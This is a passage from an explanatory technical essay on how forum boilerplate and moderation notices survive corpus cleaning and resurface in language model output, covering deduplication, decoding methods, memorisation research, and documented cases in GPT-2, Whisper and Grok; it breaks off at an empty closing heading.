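Two threads from the same board might each have 1,000 distinct sequences and share 100 of them, all from the banner, the rules, the bot comment and the closing notice. Their similarity would be 100/1,900, or about 0.05. Gao and colleagues used a threshold of about 0.5 for The Pile, and Burchell and colleagues used 0.8 for HPLT v2, so neither would treat these threads as duplicates.

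More generally, if two pages have n sequences each and share s of them, the similarity is s/(2n − s). It reaches a threshold t when

s = 2tn / (1 + t)

The pages must share two-thirds of their sequences to count as duplicates at a threshold of 0.5, and eight-ninths at 0.8. The rust page is more than half boilerplate by length, but it would probably be kept at either threshold. A thread with a one-word reply on a board with a very long banner might be removed as a duplicate.

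Gao and colleagues estimated that a simple comparison of every pair of documents in their web corpus would have taken several hundred thousand years, so they used *MinHash*. This method gives every sequence a random-looking number and records the smallest number in each document. Every sequence in the two documents combined is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two records match exactly when that sequence occurs in both. The chance of a match is therefore J, the fraction of the distinct sequences that the documents share. Repeating this k times with different numbers gives an estimate of J with a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/k).

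The Pile used 10 repetitions, which gives a standard error of about 0.16 at a similarity of 0.5. HPLT v2 used 240, which gives about 0.03 at a similarity of 0.8. The Pile's method was therefore rather imprecise near its threshold. It marked 26% of the Common Crawl documents as duplicates. A more exact estimate would make no difference to the closing notice, because the real similarity between most threads is far below either threshold.

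HPLT v2 also deduplicates only within each crawl, so a page in two crawls can appear twice in the corpus, along with its banner.

C4's third rule worked on passages, dropping repeats of any run of three sentences. On the rust page, the two sentences of the login banner and the one about the forum rules form such a run. It is the same on every thread, so the rule would delete it from all but one page. The closing notice stays because it is only two sentences long, and any run of three that contains it must include the end of the last reply, which is different in every thread. The bot comment usually stays too, because it sits between Kay's signature and a reply.

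A shorter minimum length would catch both, but it would also catch many things people often write, such as "Any help would be great. Thanks!" A builder could instead remove any repeated run of, say, 50 or more tokens, but the closing notice has only a little over 20 and would still get through.

### Counts from real corpora

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) give the fullest set of counts. They built tools to count and search text in very large collections and applied them to ten corpora, including C4, The Pile and OSCAR, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl. They listed the most common ten-token sequences in each corpus, treating punctuation marks as tokens, much as Gao and colleagues had done earlier with 13-word sequences. The table shows some of the boilerplate that Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues found.

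| Corpus | Text | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Banner asking visitors to select a forum | about 180,000 occurrences | Gao and colleagues |
| C4 | Blog notice, "You can follow any responses to this entry through" | 784,000 occurrences | *What's In My Big Data?* |
| OSCAR | Labels on buttons for sharing a page | 15.7 million occurrences | *What's In My Big Data?* |
| OSCAR | Login options on a comment form | 13.6 million occurrences | *What's In My Big Data?* |
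| OSCAR | Page telling visitors that they must register to log in | 1,790,064 identical documents | Elazar and colleagues |
| OSCAR | Page on whether a message board requires registration | 673,136 identical documents | Elazar and colleagues |

The forum banner in the first row includes the words "select the forum that you want to visit from the selection below". Gao and colleagues found about 40 billion different 13-word sequences in the data they searched. That number is far too small for all of Common Crawl but about right for The Pile's Common Crawl component, which has roughly 55 million documents. If they searched that component, the banner occurs about once for every 300 documents. The thousand most common sequences also included web server error messages, password prompts and a lot of stray HTML.

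The blog notice is the most informative entry, because C4 had been through a punctuation filter and deduplication and contains no two identical documents. The notice passed the punctuation filter because it ends with a full stop. On many blogs, the sentence before it gives the post's date and category, which change from page to page. That would explain how it got past the three-sentence deduplication rule. C4 has about 365 million documents, so at most one in 465 contains the notice, which makes up around 0.005% of all tokens in C4. But an ordinary sentence of that length may occur only once in a corpus, and repetition on this scale affects a model's output much more than the share of tokens suggests.

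Counts of OSCAR's button and login phrases overstate the number of pages that contain them. The most common login phrase runs from the end of one login option into the start of the next, so a comment form with four options contains it three times.

In OSCAR's identical documents, the boilerplate is the entire text. A crawler has no account on a message board, so when it follows a link to a members-only thread, it gets the login page. OSCAR contains nearly 1.8 million copies of the same login page, about 0.4% of its documents. Exact duplicates make up 38% of the corpus, and Elazar and colleagues note that many of them are automatic responses that blocked the crawler. Document-level deduplication would remove nearly all of these copies, but it does little about notices inside threads. OSCAR also contains many near-copies of the help pages that come with phpBB, a popular forum program.

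Choosing sources carefully reduces boilerplate but does not eliminate it. Gao and colleagues printed two random samples from each component of The Pile. One of the two from PubMed Central, a library of biomedical papers, begins in the middle of a journal's standard disclaimer about medical advice and continues directly into an introduction on knee replacement.

The forum text in these lists comes from banners, login pages and help pages. No moderation notice is among the ten most common sequences in any of the corpora, and many of those sequences are rows of dashes, dots and asterisks. AutoModerator, the program that enforces many of Reddit's local rules, signs its comments "I am a bot, and this action was performed automatically." The tenth most common sequence in C4 occurs 748,000 times, which gives a rough upper limit for how often that signature appears there. The limit is 83,300 in OpenWebText,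 a copy of GPT-2's training data, but that corpus consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and would contain few Reddit comments anyway. The search tool from Elazar and colleagues can count phrases like this exactly.

All of these figures are for open corpora. Elazar and colleagues point out that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM-2 disclosed very little about their training text, and nobody outside such companies can run the same counts on it.

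### What strict cleaning discards

C4 shows how much text strict rules can remove. Before cleaning, the English pages in its snapshot came to about 1.1 billion documents and 1.4 trillion tokens. Cleaning kept a third of the documents and a ninth of the tokens. Much of the removed text must have been worthless, but Kay's post shows how the rules can also remove an ordinary question.

Burchell and colleagues made a similar trade in building HPLT v2, writing that they preferred to lose some documents if it meant less boilerplate. Their figures suggest that this strictness had an effect. Compared with the previous version of the corpus, the share of text segments that are unique rose from 22.2% to 40.9%, and the share of short segments fell from 39.6% to 13.3%. However, a short segment may be either a menu entry or a person's brief answer to a question, such as "Steel wool."

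Line filters also remove marks that separate one speaker from another, such as name lines. Without these, Kay's signature, the bot's comment and the stranger's advice follow one another with nothing to show that they come from three sources. Freeburg tested a related effect in five base models and found that deleting headings and similar lines made the prose after them harder to predict. Changing only the way the headings were written made no difference. Those tests used prose, not forum threads, but name lines plausibly help a model in the same way.

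### Cleaning Reddit conversations

Dataset builders can avoid many of these problems by collecting posts from a site's database instead of its pages. Gao and colleagues did this for Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept only the questions and the better-rated answers. From their Ubuntu chat logs, they deleted the system messages that record people joining, leaving or changing their names. System messages are easy to find in a chat log because they have their own format, but text extracted from a crawled page has nothing to distinguish them from what people wrote.

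The builders of early dialogue models had the same advantage with Reddit, where each comment is a separate record with its author's name attached. Facebook's 2020 paper *Recipes for Building an Open-Domain Chatbot* excluded comments by known bots and comments marked as removed. A rule based on authors can delete every AutoModerator comment without examining the text, and it removes almost no real conversation. But it misses new bots that aren't yet on the list, and human moderators who paste the same warning into many threads from personal accounts.

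For DialoGPT, another chatbot model trained on Reddit, Microsoft dropped responses made of very common three-word sequences, regardless of who wrote them. A rule like this can catch the moderator's pasted warning if the warning is common enough, but it also deletes things people say to each other every day, such as "I don't know what you mean" and "thank you so much for this".

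## How does a moderation notice end up in a reply?

Some moderation notices remain in the training corpus after cleaning, and a base model learns both their wording and where they appear on a page. A closing notice follows the last post of a thread, and a bot's comment often follows the first. A question typed into a base model looks very much like a post that has just ended, so the model may continue it with either kind of notice.

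The chance of a notice therefore depends on how much the prompt resembles a forum post. In the invented figures for the rust question, 35% of the pages that open with it are forum threads. Suppose that nobody ever replied on 2.3% of those threads, so the closing notice comes directly after the question. The chance of a notice is then 0.35 × 0.023, or about 0.8%. If the prompt is the whole of Kay's post, including the yard sale, the share of forum threads might rise to 95% and the chance of a notice to 2.2%. The label "A:" cut the share of forum threads to 3.5%, which lowers the chance of a notice to about 0.08%.

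### One notice against one answer

Nearly all of a notice's improbability lies in its first words. Take a notice of 25 tokens, slightly longer than the one on the rust page, and suppose the model has just read the bare question. The first token, "This", has a probability of 0.02. The second, "thread", has 0.5, because "This" could also begin "This worked for me". The other 23 tokens have 0.99 each, since the software prints the same words every time. The probability of the whole notice is

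0.02 × 0.5 × 0.99²³ ≈ 0.0079

or about 0.8%. Once the model has written "This thread", it completes the notice 79% of the time.

Now take one particular answer of the same length, in which every token has a probability of 0.4. Its probability is

0.4²⁵ ≈ 0.00000000011

or about 1 in 9 billion. The notice is roughly 70 million times more probable than this answer.

The model will still write answers far more often than notices. When one token has a probability of 0.4, the other tokens share the remaining 0.6, and many of them also lead to good advice. For example, "Scrub the rust off with steel wool" and "Use steel wool to scrub off the rust" are different texts with the same meaning. If each position offered an average of 2.5 equally likely tokens, there would be 2.5²⁵, or about 9 billion, possible texts of 25 tokens. If the model starts an answer in 30% of samples, as in the earlier example,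 answers as a group are nearly 40 times as probable as the notice, although each individual answer is far less probable than the notice.

The most probable kind of reply may therefore be an answer even when the most probable exact text, called the *mode*, is a notice. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida and Goyal, 2023) shows more generally that mixing a tiny amount of low-entropy noise, meaning unwanted text with little variation, into ordinary text can make the mode degenerate. On the figures above, a notice with fixed wording would have to follow only about one such question in 9 billion to be as probable as the answer.

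### What each decoding method does with the notice

Sampling at a temperature of 1 uses the model's probabilities unchanged, so about 8 replies in 1,000 contain the notice. Someone who asks 20 such questions has an 85% chance of never seeing it.

Greedy decoding avoids the notice whenever another first token has a probability above 0.02, which is nearly always the case. But it gives the same output on every run, so if it produces the notice once, it will do so every time. If the model split its probability over more than fifty openings, with none above 0.02, "This" could be the most probable first token. If "thread" were then the most probable second token, everyone who asked the question would get the notice.

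*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) describes a case where one token kept a model from reproducing a long passage of its training text. Under greedy decoding, the output matched the passage until position 87, where the correct token ranked second. Greedy decoding chose the top-ranked token instead, and the output diverged from the passage. With the correct token in place, every later token would have ranked first, so sampling sometimes picks the second-ranked token and then reproduces the rest. The moderation notice is a similar case, except that its unlikely token comes at the start.

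Lowering the temperature doesn't reliably make a moderation notice less likely. For example, a model might give fifty possible first tokens, including "This", a probability of 0.02 each. After "This", it might give "thread" a probability of 0.5 and split the rest equally among fifty other tokens. A temperature of 0.7 leaves the first step unchanged, because equal probabilities stay equal, but it raises "thread" to about 0.84 and makes the later tokens in the notice even more certain. The chance of the notice roughly doubles, to 1.6%. If one first token, such as "Use", were dominant, a low temperature would also make "This" less likely, so the notice could become more or less likely overall.

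*Beam search* keeps several partial texts at each step. It extends each by every possible token, keeps a fixed number of the most probable results, and returns the most probable complete text it has found. The table compares the notice with the answer as tokens are added to each.

| Tokens written | Probability of the notice so far | Probability of the answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.40 |
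| 2 | 0.010 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.0097 | 0.0102 |
| 6 | 0.0096 | 0.0041 |
| 25 | 0.0079 | 0.0000000001 |

A partial answer is more probable than the notice for the first five tokens and less probable from the sixth onwards. Whether beam search finds the notice depends on how many partial texts it keeps. With 2.5 equally likely tokens at each position, about 100 partial answers are more probable than the notice at the fifth token, so a beam of 10 will already have dropped it. A beam of 126 cannot drop it, because probabilities sum to one and at most 125 other texts can each have a probability above the notice's 0.0079. That beam will always return the notice unless it finds a more probable text.

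Few people would encounter this problem in practice. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, reports that developers often avoid beam search for open-ended text because it takes a lot of computation. Beam search matters here mainly because it comes closest to finding a model's most probable text.

### When the most probable text is a bad one

Machine translation researchers had a similar problem before large chat models existed. A translation model also writes one token at a time, and its developers usually relied on beam search. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) asked what a perfect search would find. Each added token lowers a text's probability, so they could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They found the model's most probable translation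 for each of the 2,169 sentences in a standard English–German test set.

The most probable translation, called the mode, was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. Greedy decoding and beam search with a beam of 10 never produced an empty translation, but the beam search failed to find the mode for 57.7% of the sentences. Its translations scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, while the exact modes scored 2.1. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, the mode was almost always empty. A larger and better model still had an empty mode for 25.8% of the sentences.

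An empty translation is a single end token, so only one uncertain choice lowers its probability, while a real translation loses probability at every word. The notice has 25 tokens, but only two of them are uncertain. When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty output, many of the best-scoring translations were still too short, at about a third to half the length of the source sentence.

They describe the empty translations as a model error hidden by search errors. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) takes the same view and also reports that the empty string commonly scores highest. Yoshida and Goyal's argument suggests that the model need not be at fault, because even a model that perfectly matched a slightly noisy corpus could have a degenerate mode. Their explanation fits the notice better, because the calculation for the rust question assumes no model error, only a corpus in which some questions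 have a closing notice under them.

They also searched for exact modes in versions of the language model LLaMA-7B and still found several kinds of degenerate text. When they restricted the search to outputs of a given length, the modes became more fluent and relevant. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) adds that the mode is more likely to be empty when the input is more open-ended. A question with no surrounding document is quite open-ended for a base model.

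Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, studied how decoding methods affect the output of GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter base model. They gave it the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each method. The table shows some of their results. The typical probability per token is one divided by *perplexity*, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. A text counts as a loop if it ends with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

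| Text | Typical probability per token | Share ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 0.08 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 0.67 | 73.66% |
| Beam search with 16 partial texts | 0.68 | 28.94% |
| Sampling at a temperature of 1 | 0.04 | 0.22% |
| Sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens at 0.7 | 0.29 | 8.86% |
| Nucleus sampling at 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.36% |

Human writing is much less predictable than the output of greedy decoding or beam search. At a probability of 0.08 per token, a particular 25-token passage has a probability below 1 in 10²⁷, so comparing the notice with an invented answer at 0.4 per token was generous to the answer. The lower loop rate for beam search is partly misleading, because wider beams produced shorter texts. In one example with a beam of 64 or more, GPT-2 Large stopped immediately after the prompt, much as the translation models did.

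Text sampled from GPT-2 Large's full distribution was less predictable than human writing. A model that matched the corpus exactly would have been as predictable as human writing, so GPT-2 Large was giving too much probability to unlikely tokens. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability but together get picked fairly often. Their remedy, *nucleus sampling*, samples only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen figure, such as 0.95.

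Nucleus sampling removes a lot of nonsense, but it usually doesn't remove the notice. It drops "This", with a probability of 0.02, only if likelier tokens already add up to 0.95. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that cutting off tokens below a suitable threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero chance of coming next in real text. A closing notice meets that condition because it does come next on some pages.

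### Why longer replies carry more risk

A base model often continues past its first reply. It may answer the rust question, add a thank-you from the person who asked, and then write a second opinion. Each time a post ends, a notice could begin. Suppose the chance is 1% at each of 40 such boundaries. If the boundaries are independent, the chance of at least one notice is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

or about 33%. A model that rarely opens with a notice can therefore still include one in a third of its long outputs. The first post may be a perfectly good answer, in which case the person reading sees correct advice followed by a message that the thread is closed.

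*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula for repeated attempts to extract a training passage from a model. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts n needed for a chance of at least P is

n ≥ ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

For the notice at 0.8% a reply, an even chance of seeing it at least once takes 87 replies.

Independence is a reasonable assumption for separate replies but doubtful within one text. Holtzman and colleagues found that, for the vast majority of phrases they tested, each repetition made another more likely. A bot signature that the model has already written twice is likely to appear again, as it would on a board that adds one to every post. This concentrates the signatures in fewer outputs and brings the chance of at least one below 33%. Closing notices may instead be spread over more outputs, since a thread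 normally closes only once. Either way, the average is 0.4 notices per output, so the chance of at least one cannot exceed 40%.

### How repetition fixes the wording

The calculation used a probability of 0.99 for each later token of the notice. Research on *memorisation*, a model's ability to reproduce a passage of its training text word for word, shows that a probability this high is realistic for text that appears many times in the training data.

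Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on three versions of C4: the original, one with near-duplicate documents removed, and one with repeated runs of 50 or more tokens removed. The original contained a 61-word passage about wedding design 61,036 times, even though C4's builders had already removed duplicates. Lee and colleagues then generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt and counted the tokens that fell within passages of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training text.

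The model trained on the original C4 copied 1.9% of its tokens after one pass through the corpus and 1.6% after two. The models trained on deduplicated text copied between 0.1% and 0.3%. When the prompt was the first 32 tokens of a document with duplicates in the corpus, the original model copied 36% of its output, compared with 0.4% when the prompt came from a unique document. Many of the copied passages were advertisements, including a contractor's ad with 5,497 copies.

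These figures show that models reproduce repeated web text word for word, and that deduplication greatly reduces this. The reduction may not extend to the closing notice, which is shorter than the 50-token minimum. Lee and colleagues chose that minimum to leave a wide safety margin. They had inspected 25-token matches by hand and found no false positives, so a lower minimum might be practical.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied what makes a model memorise a passage, using GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on The Pile. They selected about 500,000 passages from The Pile, deliberately including more heavily repeated passages than a random sample would. For each passage, they gave the model everything except the last 50 tokens and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced those tokens exactly.

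Memorisation increased with the number of copies, from 2 to about 900. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points. Longer prompts also raised the share, from 33% after 50 tokens of context to 65% after 450 in the largest model. In a more representative sample, that model reproduced the end of 7% of 1,000-token passages. *ParaPO* (2025) also lists model size and repetition as influences, and adds that models show stronger memorisation on factual tasks than on reasoning tasks.

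A notice that appears under thousands of different posts has to be predictable from its own opening, since the posts before it have little in common. The effect of context may therefore count less against the notice than it seems to, even though a person asking about rust supplies none of its words. Carlini and colleagues did not test prompts as short as "This thread", so their percentages do not give the chance that a model will finish a notice from two words. They found that a beam of 100 extracted just under 2 percentage points more than greedy decoding on average. Their prompts had already led the model into the right passage, so a wide beam had little to add.

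Carlini and colleagues also tested the models that Lee and colleagues had trained. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, removing repeated runs of text cut the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2%. Above roughly 100 copies, deduplication made no difference. Carlini and colleagues suspect that any deduplication method misses some copies, which leaves many copies of very common passages. Forum notices have many thousands of copies, well above that level.

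In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence about boilerplate. They examined every passage that Pythia models could continue exactly for 32 tokens after a 32-token prompt. The models had up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on a deduplicated version of The Pile. Most of the memorised passages had at least six copies in the corpus, and the ordinary prose among these was largely web page boilerplate, religious texts, and legal text such as software licences.

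In the statistical model used by Prashanth and colleagues, copies beyond about five hardly changed the chance of memorisation. This seems to contradict Carlini and colleagues, who found a steady rise up to hundreds of copies. The difference may be partly because the statistical model also included how predictable each passage was to the language model. Repetition makes a passage more predictable, so that measure would account for some of the effect of repetition.

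Repeated passages also tend to be different kinds of text from rare ones. Carlini and colleagues found that T5 completed passages with 138 to 158 copies more easily than passages with 159 to 196, because many in the first group were mostly blank space. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models made for memorisation research, allows a cleaner comparison. Its builders removed any documents that already matched a chosen set of passages, then inserted those passages into the training text a controlled number of times. The insertions make up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus, which has 100 billion tokens.

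### Copies, templates and common phrases

A notice in a reply is not always a memorised notice. The table gives three invented examples that people easily confuse.

| What the model has produced | Example in a reply | What a search of the corpus would find |
|---|---|---|
| A verbatim copy | This thread is more than 180 days old and is no longer open for replies. | The same sentence on many pages |
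| A template with changed details | This thread is more than 217 days old and is no longer open for replies. | Similar sentences with other numbers |
| A generic phrase | Please start a new topic. | Many matches, from software and from people |

When a model reproduces a common notice word for word, it has memorised the wording, but the copy doesn't show which page the wording came from. Carlini and colleagues found that models sometimes reproduce a different training text from the expected one. For passages that appeared 100 times in the corpus, 32.6% of the outputs appeared somewhere in the corpus, but only 15.8% matched the original ending.

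Templates are common in web text because software fills in the blanks. Lee and colleagues found near-duplicate airline pages in C4 whose sales copy differed only in the countries, dates, airports and number of flights. A model trained on thousands of such pages can learn the fixed words and fill the gaps with plausible details. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) found that OLMo-7B reproduced training passages with synonyms or numbers swapped. The study detected this by comparing sequences of parts of speech instead of exact words. Prashanth and colleagues' category for reconstructed templates covers only repeating phrases and number sequences, so it would exclude a closing notice with a new number of days.

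Exact matching misses templates altogether and can also miss near-copies. Some passages that Carlini and colleagues scored as not memorised had thousands of copies in The Pile, and the model reproduced many of these passages with only a few unimportant characters wrong. In a forum notice, a wrong character could be a digit in the thread's age.

When a phrase is generic, a match with the training data does not show that the model copied any particular text. Lee and colleagues found that matches of fewer than ten tokens were so common that they covered 90% of tokens. Longer matches can also be uninformative. Carlini and colleagues checked for this by giving the same prompts to a GPT-Neo model trained on The Pile and a GPT-2 model of similar size that was not. GPT-Neo completed 40% of the passages exactly, and GPT-2 completed about 6%. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences,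 repeated tokens and common phrases.

The same comparison would help trace a suspicious line in a reply to a moderation notice in the training data. If a model trained without forum pages also writes "Please start a new topic" after an answer, the phrase is weak evidence of such a notice. A full sentence about a thread being 180 days old is much stronger evidence if only the model trained on forum pages produces it.

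## Which cases of leaked boilerplate have been documented?

Researchers have found language models reproducing software licences, site rules, error messages from web forms and the short biographies that appear under newspaper columns. The evidence for moderation notices is much weaker and consists mainly of a remark on Twitter about a group of Reddit bots. The studies of memorised text include no separate count of such notices.

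### Site rules and error messages from GPT-2

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues looked for memorised text in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens. Two-thirds had no prompt except a start-of-text token, and the rest began with 5 to 10 tokens from a web page. They ranked the samples by how suspiciously predictable they were and picked 1,800 to inspect. One of the researchers searched the web for each of these, and OpenAI checked them all against GPT-2's unreleased training text.

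The researchers found 604 different memorised passages and sorted them by hand. Of these, 54 were licences, terms of use or copyright notices, 53 were entries from forums or wikis, and 11 were text from web forms, such as menu items and requests for an email address. A passage could be in more than one category. No category covers moderation notices, so any that turned up would probably be among the forum entries or the web forms.

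These counts don't measure how often GPT-2 XL writes each kind of text. Carlini and colleagues removed near-duplicates before counting, and three of their six rankings favoured passages that GPT-2 XL predicted much better than a smaller model or a file-compression program did. For example, several hundred of the first 200,000 unprompted samples, or at least one in a thousand, were copies of the user guidelines of Vaughn Live, a video streaming site, but after the removal of duplicates they would add very little to the total of 604. Texts like these occurred thousands of times in the training data. The study doesn't explain why one site's rules were so common, but printing them on every channel's page would produce that many copies.

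The study also supports the idea that the first words of a notice are the main obstacle to reproducing it. The researchers found 273 memorised passages by prompting the model with web page openings, but the model didn't reliably reproduce any of them when given the same opening again. It did reliably reproduce nearly all of them when the prompt contained all the text before the memorised part.

In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) studied copying in more ordinary use. They gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 prompts of about 564 tokens, taken from web text outside its training set, and had it continue each for 1,100 tokens. They then searched the training corpus for every run of words in the output. Runs of more than six words were almost always new. In several cases, however, the training text contained an entire continuation of over 1,000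 words.

The copied passage they print is a series of error messages from a payment form, including requests to check a billing zip code and a tax identifier. A notice from the security company McAfee and a long run of blank lines follow. A shopper would see one of these messages at a time, if at all. The messages were probably all in the page's HTML, and extraction turned them into continuous text.

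Copied passages of 100 words occurred far more often in the training data than randomly chosen passages. One copied passage occurred 176,424 times. McCoy and colleagues do not print it, and because they count each line break as a word, it could be mostly blank lines. Their smaller models, trained only on Wikipedia, copied a standard paragraph about the Boat Race between Oxford and Cambridge that occurred 56 times in the training text. Wikipedia's articles on the individual races share many sentences, as threads on one forum share a closing notice.

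*Do Language Models Plagiarize?* (Lee, Le and colleagues, 2023) reports an example similar to Kay's signature. GPT-2 produced a sentence introducing a Breitbart columnist and podcast host, the kind a news site puts under every column by the same writer. The researchers found the sentence in a public replica of GPT-2's training corpus, which is slightly weaker evidence than a match in the original.

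Post-training does not remove all of this text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports recovering more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT. The longest was a website's terms of service, at over 4,000 characters. Others included copyright headers from code and a mixture of two software licences. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training text, so outsiders can only match the passages against other copies of the web.

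### Bots trained on Reddit

In 2019, a Reddit user called disumbrationist set up r/SubSimulatorGPT2, a subreddit (a section of Reddit) where GPT-2 bots wrote all the posts and comments. The creator's introductory post, *What is this?*, explains the method. Each bot was a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 trained further on up to about 500,000 comments from one subreddit. The training text marked where each comment began and ended and which comment it replied to. To generate a comment, the creator's program gave a bot the post, any comment it was replying to, and a header for the reply.

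This is close to an ideal setting for a moderation notice. The extra training text all came from one forum, and the prompt ended exactly where a moderator or AutoModerator might comment. The creator's post doesn't mention removing either kind of comment from the training text.

Engadget's *This AI-powered subreddit has been simulating the real thing for years* (2019) quotes the research scientist Janelle Shane, who wrote that the bots "keep trying to ban each other's posts". The article confuses the GPT-2 bots with an older project that used a much simpler method, but The A.V. Club's *Turns out a Reddit filled entirely with bots* confirms that Shane was sharing the GPT-2 version.

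Her remark is weak evidence that the bots imitated moderators. Neither article gives a count or compares a bot's comment with the training data, and ordinary Reddit users also tell each other that a post should be banned.

### Whisper's subtitle credits

A similar problem has been measured much better in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Whisper writes a transcript one token at a time, like a language model, but its predictions also depend on a recording. If nobody speaks in the recording, the correct transcript is empty.

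Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech. Most were everyday sounds from public collections, and 9,301 were artificial noise or silence. Whisper produced text for 121,378 of all the recordings (40.3%). The table shows some of the transcripts, without punctuation. The numbers of recordings are calculated from the percentages.

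| Transcript | Share of non-empty transcripts | Approximate number of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| thank you | 24.76% | 30,000 |
| thanks for watching | 10.32% | 12,500 |
| thank you for watching | 2.58% | 3,100 |
| subtitles by the amara org community | 0.46% | 560 |
| subtitles by steamteamextra | 0.03% | 40 |
| hello everyone welcome to my channel | 0.02% | 20 |

"Thank you" is so common that it gives little evidence of its source. The credit to Amara, a site where volunteers subtitle videos, is hard to explain unless Whisper's training data included subtitles. Barański and colleagues infer this from the wording and did not search the training data. Subtitlers often put their credits where nobody is speaking, such as at the end of a video. A model trained on such files could learn to write a credit when it detects no speech, just as a base model can learn to write a closing notice after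 the last post.

The sound had a limited effect on the wording. When the researchers cut or extended the same recordings to different lengths, Whisper often produced different text. In one set of 200 sounds, it produced text for 52% of the one-second versions, 12% of the ten-second versions and 62% of the thirty-second versions. At both one and thirty seconds, the thirty most common transcripts made up about 84% of the output.

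In another experiment, they added noises before or after clear speech and counted transcripts that contained a loop or a stock phrase from a list they had compiled. With a beam of 1, they flagged 19.5% of the transcripts, and a quarter of these contained a stock phrase. With a beam of 5, they flagged 28.2%, and just over half of these contained one. The share of all transcripts with a stock phrase therefore rose from about 5% to about 15%. One would expect this increase if the stock phrases are among the model's most probable texts and a wider beam search is more likely to find them.

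The 40.3% rate applies to one collection of sounds. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.88% for the same version of Whisper on its own test set. Invented text is much rarer in normal use. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a study by Koenecke and colleagues in which about 1% of transcriptions had content that the recording did not support, with higher rates for recordings with long pauses. A bare question gives a base model more information than silence gives Whisper, so Whisper's rates can't be used to estimate how often a base model produces moderation notices.

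### Grok and OpenAI's policy

A chatbot's stock phrases can become boilerplate when people paste its replies across the web. In December 2023, a user of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, posted a screenshot of it refusing a request. The Hindu reports that the refusal cited OpenAI's use case policy, although OpenAI had nothing to do with Grok. Wccftech implies that the request involved malicious code. According to Nairametrics, a reply to another user directed them to report a problem to OpenAI's support address.

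Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, replied that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that xAI had accidentally included some of it in Grok's training data. He called the problem very rare and denied that xAI had used any of OpenAI's code. The Daily Dot reports that many people were unconvinced.

His explanation is plausible, since a refusal that appears on thousands of pages would be easy to memorise. But Grok was a chat product, and it could also have learned the sentence from ChatGPT's answers if its post-training data included them. The screenshots are consistent with both explanations, and nobody outside xAI can search the training text to decide between them.

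### Searching a corpus for the source

If the corpus is public, anyone can search it for the exact words. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that does this with a *suffix array*. The engine treats the corpus as one long row of tokens. The text from any position to the end of the row is called a *suffix*. The array lists all positions in alphabetical order of their suffixes, so all occurrences of "This thread is more than" are next to each other in the list.

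To find an edge of the block, the program compares the phrase with the middle entry of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the edge, and repeats. A list of 5 trillion entries takes about 43 steps, because 2⁴³ is nearly 9 trillion. The distance between the two edges is the number of occurrences. The engine's developers indexed four corpora, including C4 and The Pile, which total 5 trillion tokens. At 7 bytes per token, the index takes up 35 terabytes.

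*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of index to whole replies. It works with the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data is published in full. For one of these models, the data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. From each position in a reply, the tool finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data. It drops any run that lies inside a longer one, and no run can continue past a full stop or a line break.

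Many of the remaining runs are ordinary English. To find the distinctive ones, OLMoTrace multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each run. The process takes about 4.5 seconds for an average reply.

Suppose an OLMo model ended its advice about the pan with the closing notice. OLMoTrace would treat the notice's two sentences as separate runs. It would probably keep the sentence about the thread's age, but it might drop "Please start a new topic", which is short and made of common words. When more than ten documents match, OLMoTrace chooses ten at random, so a user would need to query the index directly to count the copies. It also ranks documents by how closely their wording resembles the whole conversation, so a thread about cast iron might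 come first even if the model had learned the notice mostly from threads about other things.

### What a match does not prove

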